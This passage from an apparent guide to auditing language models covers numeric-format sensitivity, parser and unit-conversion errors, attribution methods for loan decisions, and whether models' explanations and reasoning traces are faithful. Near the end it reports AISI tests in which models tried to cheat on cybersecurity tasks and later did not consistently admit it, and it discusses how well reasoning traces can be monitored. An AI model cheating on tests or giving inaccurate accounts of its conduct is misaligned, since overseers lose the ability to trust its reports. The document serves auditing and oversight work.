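These figures probably overstate the difficulty of the arithmetic, because they include prompts that required the answer in the same format as the question. When Reddy and colleagues accepted answers in any format, most of the large models did nearly as well as they did on plain digits. Showing a model two solved examples also restored much of the lost accuracy.

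The last format can also be ambiguous. In the sum 922.436,38 + 4.359, the second number means four thousand three hundred and fifty-nine, but you can tell that only from the first number. A model that reads it as slightly more than four will be off by more than 4,000 even if it adds correctly, and the researchers would have counted that as an arithmetic error. To avoid this, an auditor can choose numbers that have only one reading or state the convention in the prompt.

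Using more tokens per digit also lowered the odds of a right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only one of the four large models that splits every number into single digits, did worst on formatted numbers. But *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens gave better arithmetic, so an auditor can't predict a model's weaknesses from its tokens alone. For some models, the auditor can't see the tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5's tokeniser isn't public, so Reddy and colleagues could report only the number of tokens in the sum above, which is 12 in most formats and 14 with Indian grouping.

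The researchers also rewrote the expressions in 20 other scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai. The four large models translated numbers into ordinary digits with average accuracy between 77% and 92%. But when the researchers changed only the script of the digits in a calculation, accuracy fell by roughly 66% to 87% on average. Some of that loss may come from writing the answer, since the prompt asked for it in the same script. A model that passes a test of reading Devanagari digits may still fail to calculate with them, so an auditor should test the task that users set.

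### One problem in several notations

Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, built the most systematic test of this kind. A program generated 3,600 short word problems of six types, each with an exact answer. It then rewrote the quantities in five ways, producing 1,000 extra prompts for each, which makes 8,600 prompts in all:

- Fractions: 0.5 becomes 1/2.
- Scientific notation: 8230 becomes 8.23 × 10³.
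- Percentages: 25% becomes 0.25, or the reverse.
- Number words: 12 becomes "twelve".
- Units: 2 m becomes 200 cm, while the question still asks for the answer in metres.

The program never rounded anything, so every rewrite is exactly equivalent to its original. An original and its rewrites form a set that Atta-Duncan calls an orbit. Let y be the right answer and z₁, z₂ and so on the model's answers to the versions in the set. The model is correct over the set if

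zᵢ = y for every version i

and invariant over the set if

zᵢ = zⱼ for every pair of versions i and j.

A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version is invariant but not correct. A model fails the tests for both invariance and correctness if its answer to any version is unreadable.

The study tested five open-weight systems from three model families. Two are the same Qwen model, compressed to about 4 and 8 bits per weight. The scores below are percentages, corrected as the next subsection explains.

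| System | Original | Scientific | Units | Fractions | Percentages | Words | All versions right | All versions agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 100 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 99.5 | 90.2 | 99.7 | 92.8 | 97.7 | 100 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 99.5 | 88.6 | 99.9 | 91.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6 | 98.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 100 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
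| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9 | 99.6 | 69.9 | 87.4 | 91.4 | 99.7 | 84.8 | 85.1 |

The last two columns are almost identical because the models rarely gave the same wrong answer to every version. Mistral did so most often, on 0.28% of problems.

The "Original" column covers all 3,600 problems, but each rewrite applies to only 1,000 of them, so comparing along a row can mislead. On the 1,000 problems used for the percentage rewrite, Mistral scored 91.6% in the original notation and 91.4% in the rewrite. Its score appears to drop by more than 5 points along the row because those problems were harder for it than the full set.

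The two 9-billion-parameter Qwen systems scored low on scientific notation for another reason. The study capped replies at 1,024 tokens, and 85 replies from one system and 110 from the other hit the limit before giving an answer. Without those replies, the scores are 98.6% and 99.6%.

The replies were that long because Qwen wrote out its working even with its reasoning mode off, and it wrote more for some notations than for others. For the 4-bit system, the median reply length rose from 189 tokens on the original problems to 467 on those in scientific notation. Mistral's rose from 12 to 109 when the problem contained fractions. An auditor who rewrites a decimal as a fraction may therefore be comparing an answer given alone with one that follows written working.

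When a model answers the same problem differently in two notations, the disagreement alone is weak evidence against the original answer. Atta-Duncan asked 120 of the problems in three notations each and flagged any disagreement. Across all the systems and settings, one of the 122 flags marked a real error and the rest were false alarms. Rewording the same problems produced 15 flags, all false. The models made very few errors on these problems, so the experiment can't show how well the method would work on harder ones.

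The study is limited because all its problems come from templates, each system answered each prompt once, and Atta-Duncan re-sent only ten prompts per system to check for noise.

### When the scoring software is wrong

Those scores include a correction for a problem in the parser, the software that marked the answers. Every prompt required a final line with a number and a unit but didn't specify which notations were acceptable. The parser accepted 14940 and 1.494e4 but rejected "1.494 x 10^4 liters", which is the same quantity in the form most textbooks use. Models tended to answer in that form when the question used it.

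| System | Scientific notation, strict parser | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 34.7% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 14.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 22.6% | 88.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | 98.8% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.5% | 99.6% |

An auditor who saw only the strict scores would wrongly conclude that scientific notation makes GPT-OSS-20B much worse at arithmetic. A significance test wouldn't expose the mistake, because the parser rejected correct answers so consistently that the McNemar test gives a p-value below 10⁻²⁹⁴ for the model's drop in score.

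Atta-Duncan corrected the scores by removing bold and similar markup, ignoring capitalization in the label before the answer, and converting "× 10^k" to the form the parser accepts. No second language model judged the replies. An auditor needs the raw replies to make such corrections, and should read a sample of those the parser rejected before reporting any effect of notation.

A parser can also accept an answer that is badly wrong, as long as it has the right form.

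### Off by exactly 10, 100 or 1,000

One problem asks for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. The total is 11 × 330 = 3630 centimetres, or 36.3 metres. Mistral Small 4 correctly wrote 3630 centimetres in a line of working, but then gave 3630 metres as its final answer. This is 100 times too large, but the parser accepted it because it was a number followed by a valid unit.

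Mistral made many errors like this. On the 1,000 problems with a unit version, its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9%, and of the 301 wrong answers, 265 differed from the right one by an exact power of ten:

| Factor | Errors |
|---|---|
| 10 | 96 |
| 100 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 99 |

Random slips in multiplication wouldn't produce this pattern. Atta-Duncan considers it consistent with the model calculating in the smaller unit and attaching the name of the larger one, as in the reply about the boards, but also says that the outputs don't identify the internal mechanism. The counts support that caution. The study converts centimetres to metres, millilitres to litres and metres to kilometres, using factors of 100 or 1,000. Swapping the unit name can't make an answer wrong by a factor of 10, so it explains at most 169 of the 265 errors. The other 96 need a different explanation, such as moving the decimal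 point the wrong number of places during conversion.

The boards example is also unusual in showing its working. At least three-quarters of Mistral's replies to unit versions were 13 tokens or shorter, which leaves little room for anything but the final line. Those replies don't show whether the model worked in centimetres first.

Mistral could convert units in some types of problem but was much less accurate on others. It scored 98.0% on unit versions that combined volumes and 93.5% on differences between distances, but 61.0% on fractions of a capacity and 44.3% on repeated lengths like the boards. An auditor who tested only one of these types could have missed the weakness or overestimated it.

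### Comparing quantities in different units

Comparing two quantities needs no final conversion, but the model still has to take account of both the numbers and the units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They measured how close each comparison was with

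margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units, and the logarithms are to base 10. A positive margin means the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute 1.96 in favour of the centimetres and the units contribute 2 in favour of the metres, so the margin is −0.04.

All seven models were accurate when the margin was large and became less accurate as it approached zero. That alone doesn't rule out conversion, since a model could convert both quantities exactly and then compare them imprecisely. So the researchers used several sets of facts about the question to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer. These are the shares of the variation in that preference that each set explained for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model comparing metric lengths. In a close pair, one quantity is at most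 about 1.6 times the other.

| Facts used for the prediction | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The margin | 69% | 2% |
| Both quantities, converted to one scale | 69% | 4% |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

For close pairs, the converted quantities explained almost none of the model's preference, while two crude comparisons, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained most of it. When the units in a close pair differ, these two comparisons always favour opposite answers. A model that leans towards the larger unit will correctly choose 1.2 m as larger than 110 cm but wrongly choose it over 130 cm, so an auditor needs both kinds of pair.

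Sasaki and colleagues also located parts of the networks' activations that tracked the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, then replaced them with values from other questions. The answers changed as predicted more often than when the researchers replaced the parts that tracked the converted quantities. They say that their results don't uniquely identify the computation, but they offer a simpler description that predicts the model's behaviour well.

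The same pattern appeared in Qwen3, which mostly splits numbers into single digits, and in Olmo 3, which mostly groups them in threes, so tokenisation is unlikely to be the main cause. The models in these tests answered immediately. In sample replies, a Qwen3 model that reasons in writing often made correct conversions, though on easy pairs it sometimes wrote only that one quantity was clearly larger.

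This is a reason to doubt a vendor's claim that a model converts every weight to grams, at least if the model answers without writing out its working. It doesn't disprove the claim, because the vendor's model may differ from these seven.

### Errors of exactly one hundred

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. Many answers were 100 too low, which is a different error from being 100 times too high. They also measured the length beyond which a model stops giving the exact count most of the time. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627.

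Beyond that point, some wrong answers were round numbers that looked like guesses. Others kept most of the count and lost a round amount, such as 197 for 297. One possible explanation is that the model had the right count and slipped while writing the digits. To test this, Dai and Fan asked for the count as ordinary digits, in English words, and as four digits with spaces between them. Of the seven configurations that followed the instructions, only Gemini 3.7 Flash made errors of a hundred:

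| Format of the answer | Errors past the limit | Exactly 100 too low |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 47 | 32 |
| English words | 62 | 31 |
| Spaced digits | 58 | 42 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash made the same error when it gave the answer in words, so writing the digits of the final answer didn't cause it. But the model reasons before it answers, and the error could have happened in its reasoning text. An auditor can test any suspicious numerical error the same way. If the error disappears when the model is asked to answer in words, the way it writes numbers is a likely cause.

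The separator between items mattered too. Claude Sonnet 5 counted up to 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). A second run with commas gave 64, so single measurements are noisy, but 64 is still far above 19. The number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of such differences within a model.

### A test set to reuse

The questions below cover this section's main features. Each wrong answer suggests a rule that could have produced it, though other rules could have too.

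| Feature | Question | Right answer | Wrong answer and a possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit count | Which is larger, 998 or 1003? | 1003 | 998: compare the first digits only |
| Separators | Which is larger, 1,250 or 985? | 1,250 | 985: read the comma as a decimal point |
| Decimals | Which is larger, 7.15 or 7.8? | 7.8 | 7.15: read the decimals as fifteen and eight |
| Decimals | Which is larger, 7.05 or 7.8? | 7.8 | 7.05: more digits wins |
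| Fractions | Which is larger, 3/8 or 1/2? | 1/2 | 3/8: compare the top numbers only |
| Unit pairs | Which is larger, 115 cm or 1.2 m? | 1.2 m | 115 cm: ignore the units |
| Unit pairs | Which is larger, 125 cm or 1.2 m? | 125 cm | 1.2 m: larger unit wins |
| Conversion | How many metres are 7 shelves of 240 cm? | 16.8 | 1680: keep the centimetres and change the name; 168: decimal point one place out |
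| Conversion | How many metres are 7 shelves of 240 mm? | 1.68 | 1680: keep the millimetres and change the name; 16.8: decimal point one place out |

The auditor should write about 20 versions of each question with new numbers, keeping the feature that makes the wrong answer informative. The auditor should also ask each comparison in both orders, such as "1,250 or 985" and "985 or 1,250", and count it as correct only if the model gets both right. The whole set is 320 queries, or 640 if the auditor sends each one twice to measure the noise floor.

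Before starting, the auditor should list the acceptable forms of each answer, so that "1.2 m", "1.2 metres" and "120 cm" all count as the same quantity. The auditor should count replies that contain working separately, and should also keep the results for each row of the table separate, because an average over all nine could hide a failure as large as Mistral's with the boards. As with repeats of a single prompt, 20 correct results in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 14%.

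## Finding which part of the input made the difference

When a model rejects a loan application, the applicant will probably ask whether her income, her postcode or an old debt was responsible, rather than ask about commas or notation. To answer her, an auditor has to change the facts in her file, using the same paired and repeated queries as for changes of layout. Choosing what to change is harder than it is for layout, because two reasonable ways of testing the same fact can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it mattered.

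### Deleting a fact or replacing it

The simplest test is to delete one fact, such as the applicant's postcode, and measure how the approval rate changes. But the deletion also makes the application incomplete, so if approvals fall, the cause may be the missing information rather than where the applicant lives.

The remaining text can also reveal what the auditor deleted. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked seven models more than 60 million questions about whether a short list contained a given item. For some questions, they deleted an item, such as one of the four suits of cards, and then asked whether the list contained it. The models wrongly said yes 1.2% of the time on average, compared with 0.8% when the item came from a different list, presumably because the three remaining suits suggest the fourth. Similarly, if an auditor deletes the postcode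 from a loan file, a model may still be able to infer it from the street and town.

A counterfactual is the same case with one attribute changed. For example, the auditor can replace the postcode with another one. This keeps the file complete, but the result depends on which postcode the auditor chooses. If a postcode from a richer area raises the approval rate by 10 points and one from a poorer area lowers it by 10, the average effect is zero even though the model responds to postcodes. The auditor should try several replacements and report each result separately.

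The auditor also has to decide which other details should change. If only the postcode changes, it will no longer match the street and town, and the model may react to the mismatch. Changing all three avoids this, but then the test measures the effect of the whole address. Neither test shows what would have happened if the applicant had lived elsewhere for years, since her rent and employer might also have been different.

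### Two facts that are each enough

Suppose a model rejects every file that mentions a current bankruptcy, and every file that mentions a court judgment for unpaid debt. This applicant has both, and the rest of her file is clean. Counting a rejection as 1 and an approval as 0, the results are:

| Facts in the file | Decision |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Bankruptcy only | 1 |
| Judgment only | 1 |
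| Both | 1 |

Suppose an applicant's file lists a bankruptcy and a court judgment, and the model rejects the application. If the auditor deletes the bankruptcy, the model still rejects the application because of the judgment, so the effect is 0. Deleting only the judgment also has an effect of 0. An auditor who deletes one fact at a time would conclude that neither mattered. But adding either fact to a file with neither changes the decision from approval to rejection, an effect of 1.

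Shapley values give a third result. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply them here, imagine adding the facts to an empty file one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that each fact makes when it arrives. For fact i among n facts,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other facts, |S| is the number of facts in S, and v is the model's output when the file contains only those facts. With two facts, both weights are ½. The bankruptcy changes the output by 1 when it arrives first and by 0 when it arrives second, so its value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The judgment also gets ½.

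All three numbers are correct, because they measure different things. The 0 means this application would still have failed without the bankruptcy. The 1 means a bankruptcy is enough to get an otherwise clean application rejected. The ½ is the bankruptcy's share of the total effect, averaged over the possible orders. An applicant who wants to know whether clearing the bankruptcy would get her the loan needs the first number, while a lender checking whether its model treats bankruptcy as disqualifying needs the second.

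The Shapley value alone can't separate this model from one that rejects only applicants with both problems:

| | Either fact is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of deleting one fact | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of adding one fact to a clean file | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each fact | ½ | ½ |

It helps to report whether a fact was necessary for the answer and whether it was sufficient. *A comprehensive interpretable machine learning framework for mild cognitive impairment* calculates both for its diagnostic model, alongside a ranking of features.

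Real models give rates instead of zeros and ones. Suppose the rejection rate is 10% with neither fact, 95% with the bankruptcy, 90% with the judgment and 97% with both. The Shapley values are 46 points for the bankruptcy and 41 for the judgment, which add up to the full 87-point difference. Deleting the judgment from a file with both facts lowers the rate by only 2 points. By the sample-size formula used for repeated queries, an auditor would need about 1,500 repeats of each version to detect that. Adding the judgment to a file with neither fact raises the rate by 80 points, which a handful of repeats would reveal.

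The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of facts. Twenty facts have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million versions of the file, each of which must be run several times. Software for this purpose, usually called SHAP, approximates the values, for example by sampling the orders. A hundred random orders of 20 facts require at most 2,100 versions.

Hergert and colleagues had results for every combination because their questions were short. They calculated Shapley values for features of the wording, such as the type of bracket around the list. The most important feature was different in every model they show. Some models did better with the list first, while others did better with the item first. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a ranking from one model applies to another.

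### Comparing two sets of written answers

Approval rates work for decisions, but a model that gives legal advice may write a different paragraph every time. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, propose a method for such replies called Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA). It needs no output probabilities and works through the prompt word by word:

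1. Choose a word and find close substitutes. The researchers used GPT-4 for this. For "executive", their list has "administrator", "officer" and "manager".
2. Collect many answers to the original prompt and to each altered prompt. Their sample code collects 40 for each.
3. Use a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. Answers that make the same point in different words should get similar lists.
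4. Measure the distance between the two groups of answers, allowing for the variation within each group.
5. Run a permutation test on that distance, using 500 random splits of the 80 answers, to get a p-value.
6. Average the results over the substitutes, move to the next word, and colour the prompt to show which words had the largest effects.

The measure in step 4 is the energy distance,

E = 2A − B − C

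where A is the average distance between an answer to the original prompt and an answer to the altered one, B is the average distance between two answers to the original, and C is the average distance between two answers to the altered prompt. If the change has no effect, all three are about equal and E is close to zero. For a yes-or-no decision, where two answers are at distance 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, E works out as 2(p₁ − p₂)², with p₁ and p₂ the approval rates. An auditor of loan decisions can therefore compare the approval rates directly and keep DBSA for longer replies.

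In one example from Rauba and colleagues, a model's legal advice depends most on the words for the alleged crime. In another, it depends heavily on the person's name. The name should be irrelevant, so this would be a good reason to investigate further. In a medical example, none of the five largest word effects was statistically significant, and they conclude that the model is stable. That conclusion is too strong, because a small sample of answers can easily miss a moderate effect.

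Using close substitutes also limits what DBSA can find. Replacing "defendant" with "accused" barely changes the facts, so a large effect would mostly indicate sensitivity to wording. A small effect for "bankruptcy" wouldn't show that bankruptcy is unimportant, because a synonym leaves the bankruptcy in the input. Names are an exception because any substitute refers to someone else. Rauba and colleagues distinguish their question from the question of how an answer would change if a sensitive attribute were different. An auditor asking the second question can keep steps 2 to 5 and use a chosen counterfactual instead of a synonym.

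The method also takes many queries. One of the researchers' prompts has 32 words and 4 punctuation marks. Testing it with three substitutes for each and 40 answers per version requires 36 × 3 × 40 = 4,320 answers, plus 40 for the original. A 1,000-word loan prompt would require about 120,000. Testing 36 positions lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.05 / 36 ≈ 0.0014, which is too small for 500 random splits to measure. Using more splits fixes this without more queries, because the splits reuse the same answers.

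Rankings of words by their effect differed greatly between models. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The highest for any pair of models was 0.44. Rauba and colleagues attribute this to real differences between the models, but noise may explain part of it, since the order of words that have almost no effect is largely random.

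### Interactions that shift while the answer stays the same

DBSA changes one word at a time, so like single deletions it can miss two facts that are each enough. The missing information is the interaction between them:

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

This is −1 when either fact is enough and +1 when the model needs both. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, extend the calculation to every combination of words in a multiple-choice question. For a set of words S, the interaction is

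I(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where T runs over all subsets of S, including the empty set and S itself. Here v(T) is log(p / (1 − p)), with p the probability of the correct answer's token when the model sees only the words in T.

One of their questions asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. The question and its options contain 13 words, each of which can be present or masked, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 versions. The researchers calculated the interactions between words, then recalculated them after a small change to the surrounding template, such as writing "ANSWERS" in place of "Answers". The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61. The one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer changed from right to wrong.

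In another example, the model still correctly answered D after "Answer" was changed to "ANSWER", but many of the estimated interactions changed sign or size. Across the individual cases where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the larger interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Qin and colleagues scored 50 open-weight models on how much their interactions changed. The scores ranged from 1.27 to 1.75, out of a maximum of 2. Larger models generally scored lower than smaller ones in the same series, and including a solved example in the prompt also lowered the score.

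A model's answer can therefore stay the same even when the way it responds to combinations of words changes. Qin and colleagues also describe interactions as the model's internal logic, partly because the interactions add up exactly to the output for every masked input. But that is true of any function, including a stored table of answers. The researchers calculate interactions entirely from outputs, so two networks with identical output probabilities would have identical interactions even if they used different procedures.

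There is also more than one way to break down the same outputs. Qin and colleagues use "and" effects, which require every word in a set to be present, and "or" effects, which require at least one. The loan example can be broken down into three "and" effects (1, 1 and −1) or a single "or" effect of 1. The researchers choose the breakdown that makes the effects smallest in total, so some of the shifts they observed may come from that choice.

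The analysis requires more than black-box access. For every masked version, the auditor needs the probability of one specific token, even when that token is too unlikely to appear among the top candidates. The auditor also has to insert special mask tokens, which is practical on a self-hosted open model. Neither is possible through the public interface to GPT-6 Astra, which returns no output probabilities. Estimating them from repeated answers would take hundreds or thousands of repeats for each of the 8,192 versions.

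Masking can also produce inputs unlike anything a user would send. For many of the Qwen models, Qin and colleagues mask words with a padding token that also marks the end of a text, so a question can have several end-of-text markers in the middle. They argue that a dedicated token removes a word's meaning cleanly, but some of the instability they measured may come from the model's behaviour on such inputs. To reduce the number of versions, they also treat phrases as single units and leave uninformative words unmasked. Treating each fact in a loan file as a single unit would likewise reduce the number of versions, and it would produce more natural text.

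### What importance scores cannot establish

An applicant may not be able to answer her question from importance scores, even if they are calculated perfectly. Suppose a model approves 30% of applications like hers at an income of 30,000 and 70% at her actual income of 40,000. Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual case and its output for a reference case. If the reference case differs only in having an income of 30,000, income must get a score of 40 percentage points.

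Income's score of 40 points doesn't show whether a raise to 41,000 would help her. If the approval rate climbs steadily with income, the raise would increase her chances to 74%. If the rate peaks at 80% for an income of 38,000 and then falls steadily, the raise would lower her chances to 65%. The score is the same in both cases because it depends only on the rates at 30,000 and 40,000. It would be zero if those two rates were equal, however much the rate varied at other incomes.

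Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024). It covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of the two models' scores. For any moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

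The theorem limits what an auditor can infer from the scores, but not what the auditor can learn by testing the model directly. To find out whether a raise to 41,000 would help, the auditor can submit the application with that income. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise note that, for a precisely stated question, repeated evaluations of the model can outperform more complex attribution methods. Many evaluations can take a lot of compute, but a single counterfactual compares only two inputs.

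The results of direct tests can still be misread. Suppose a warehouse model estimates the weight of the goods in a crate by subtracting the weight of the empty crate from the total. If heavy and light crates hold the same weight of goods on average, the weight of the empty crate has no statistical association with the weight of the goods. Changing it still changes the answer, as it should. Researchers call such an input a suppressor variable, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists both Shapley values and counterfactuals among the methods that give suppressors importance. The test correctly shows that the model uses the crate's weight, but not that heavier crates hold more or fewer goods. For the same reason, an effect of postcode on approvals isn't evidence that postcodes predict who repays.

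Facts that carry nearly the same information are also hard to rank by influence. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, claims that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and that which of two ranks higher is effectively a coin flip. If a file gives both monthly and annual income, changing only one also makes the file inconsistent, so the auditor should change them together and report one effect for income.

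### Searching a long file

A direct test needs a candidate fact, and a loan file may contain 32 facts. To narrow them down, the auditor can split the facts into two halves and test the file with each half replaced in turn by ordinary, favourable values. Deleting the facts without replacing them could lead the model to reject the file for missing information. Before starting, the auditor should check that the model approves a complete file containing only the replacement values.

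If only one fact is responsible for the rejection, the rejection disappears when the auditor replaces the half of the facts that contains it. By repeatedly halving the set, the auditor can find that fact among 32 facts in five rounds. With 20 repeats of each version, this takes about 200 queries.

If the bankruptcy and the judgment are in different halves, the model rejects the application whichever half the auditor replaces, because the other half still contains a sufficient reason. The auditor should then search each half separately. If replacing either half alone leads to approval, the rejection probably depends on something in both, and the auditor should keep one half fixed while searching the other.

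The facts that such a search finds are only candidates, because the auditor picked them after seeing the results. The auditor should therefore write down the counterfactual for each candidate and test it with new queries.

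## Asking for reasons: explanations and reasoning traces

Searching a loan file for the facts behind a rejection can take about 200 queries, while asking the model why it rejected the application takes one. The reply usually names a fact or two and reads well, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text. The auditor, who may be tempted to skip the search, still has to check separately whether the reply matches what produced the decision.

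### New text from a new run

Suppose the model replied "Reject" to an application and the auditor then asks why. The model now runs with its own decision as part of the input. It continues a text in which an application was rejected and someone wants to know the reason, and its training data contains many examples of how people answer that question.

The new run can draw on the values that the network computed on the way to "Reject", so the explanation could contain some information about how the decision came about. Nothing guarantees that it does, because training mostly rewards explanations that read naturally and satisfy people, and developers seldom have a record of the computation to compare them with.

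An auditor can test how much a fluent explanation proves by asking the model to explain a decision it never made. If the interface allows it, the auditor takes a file the model nearly always rejects, fills in "Approve" as the model's earlier reply, and asks why. If the model explains the invented approval as fluently as it explains the rejection, fluency is not evidence that its explanation of the rejection is true.

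It's more useful to treat an explanation as a hypothesis to test. Suppose the model writes that it rejected an applicant because of her bankruptcy. If her file also contains a court judgment, and either problem is usually enough for a rejection, as in the earlier example, then clearing the bankruptcy probably won't get her the loan. But the explanation has some basis, because the bankruptcy alone would usually lead to rejection in an otherwise clean file. Only the counterfactual tests can show whether the bankruptcy was necessary for the rejection or would have been enough on its own.

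### How a model explained its own addition

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of an answer with the computation that produced it. The researchers had white-box access to the model and gave it the sum 36 + 59. They built a more readable approximation of the network and traced which internal features influenced which others.

They found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other computed its last digit exactly from the 6 and the 9. Together these are enough to determine the sum, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to the range 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, and the network doesn't need to carry the 1.

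When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach that method, so it appears throughout the training text. It also gives the right answer, so no number of correct sums could have revealed that the model had used a different method.

This is a single example from one older model, and the approximation doesn't capture everything in the network. Anthropic's researchers wrote that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The question "How did you get that?" is also ambiguous. It can be a request for a method the reader could follow, and carrying the one is a good reply to that. But an auditor who wanted to know what the network had computed would still have received the wrong account.

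### Evidence that models know something about themselves

To check a model's account of how it makes decisions, a researcher needs to know how it actually makes them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) therefore trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays using randomly generated weights, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet surroundings. The training examples contained only choices, not the weights, but the models could report the weights fairly accurately when asked. Further training in reporting weights made their reports more accurate, including for decisions that training didn't cover.

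In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) looked for knowledge that only the model has. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, which suggests that it used something beyond the records. This worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) ran a white-box experiment that inserted the activation pattern for a concept into the network, then asked whether the model noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, naming the concept about 20% of the time.

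Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found contrary evidence in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They compared what 21 open models wrote about sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. They found no sign that a model's statements matched its own probabilities better than they matched a very similar model's probabilities.

Models are also unreliable when asked about their own misconduct. After cybersecurity tests in which models had tried to cheat, AISI asked them what they had done. The Decoder reports that they did not consistently admit to cheating and described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases. According to AISI, even when models acknowledged the action, they often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Some of these failures may therefore reflect confusion about the rules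 rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

The positive results on self-knowledge come from simple or specially trained behaviour, and a model's decision to reject a loan may be neither. The model's explanation of that decision might draw on real self-knowledge, but an auditor can't tell from the wording whether it does.

### Switching reasoning on afterwards

If the log contains an answer without a trace, an auditor might send the question again with reasoning switched on and read what the model writes, but this tests a different process. When a model adding 36 and 59 writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", later forward passes can use those steps, so carrying may be part of how it gets to 95. Claude 3.5 Haiku got to 95 without writing any steps, by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit. Even though the answer is the same, the trace from the second run describes at best only the second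 run. Similarly, models comparing quantities in different units often converted them correctly when they reasoned in writing but relied on crude comparisons when they answered at once.

The auditor can at least check whether the model makes the same decisions with and without reasoning. Suppose it rejects an application in 97 of 100 runs without reasoning and in 60 of 100 with it. The traces then come from a process that approves the application 40% of the time, so they can't fully explain one that approves it only 3% of the time. If the model rejects the application in 97 of 100 runs in both settings, the traces could describe the original process, but they may not, as the addition example shows.

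Rerunning the model with reasoning is still worthwhile. If it usually approves the application after reasoning carefully in writing, the lender has a good reason to review the rejection, whatever caused it. The traces may also include facts the auditor hadn't thought to test.

The same caution applies when the disputed answer did come with reasoning. The model samples its reasoning token by token, so a rerun usually produces a different trace. Only the original trace can have contributed to the original answer, so an auditor who wants it needs to get it from the log.

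### Full traces, summaries and counts

Outside auditors often can't get the original trace. Guan, Wang and colleagues compared models from several companies in *Monitoring Monitorability* and could get full traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. They left out the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and the Claude 4 series because their interfaces gave only summaries. Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models also return no raw trace, so auditors who need a full one are now mostly limited to open-weight models.

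With a full trace, an auditor can search for any use of the postcode and check each calculation against the file, though reading the trace may take some effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes AISI's findings from studying Astra's raw reasoning before release. AISI found the reasoning generally understandable, but more compressed than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. It expected some of those phrases to make sense with more context.

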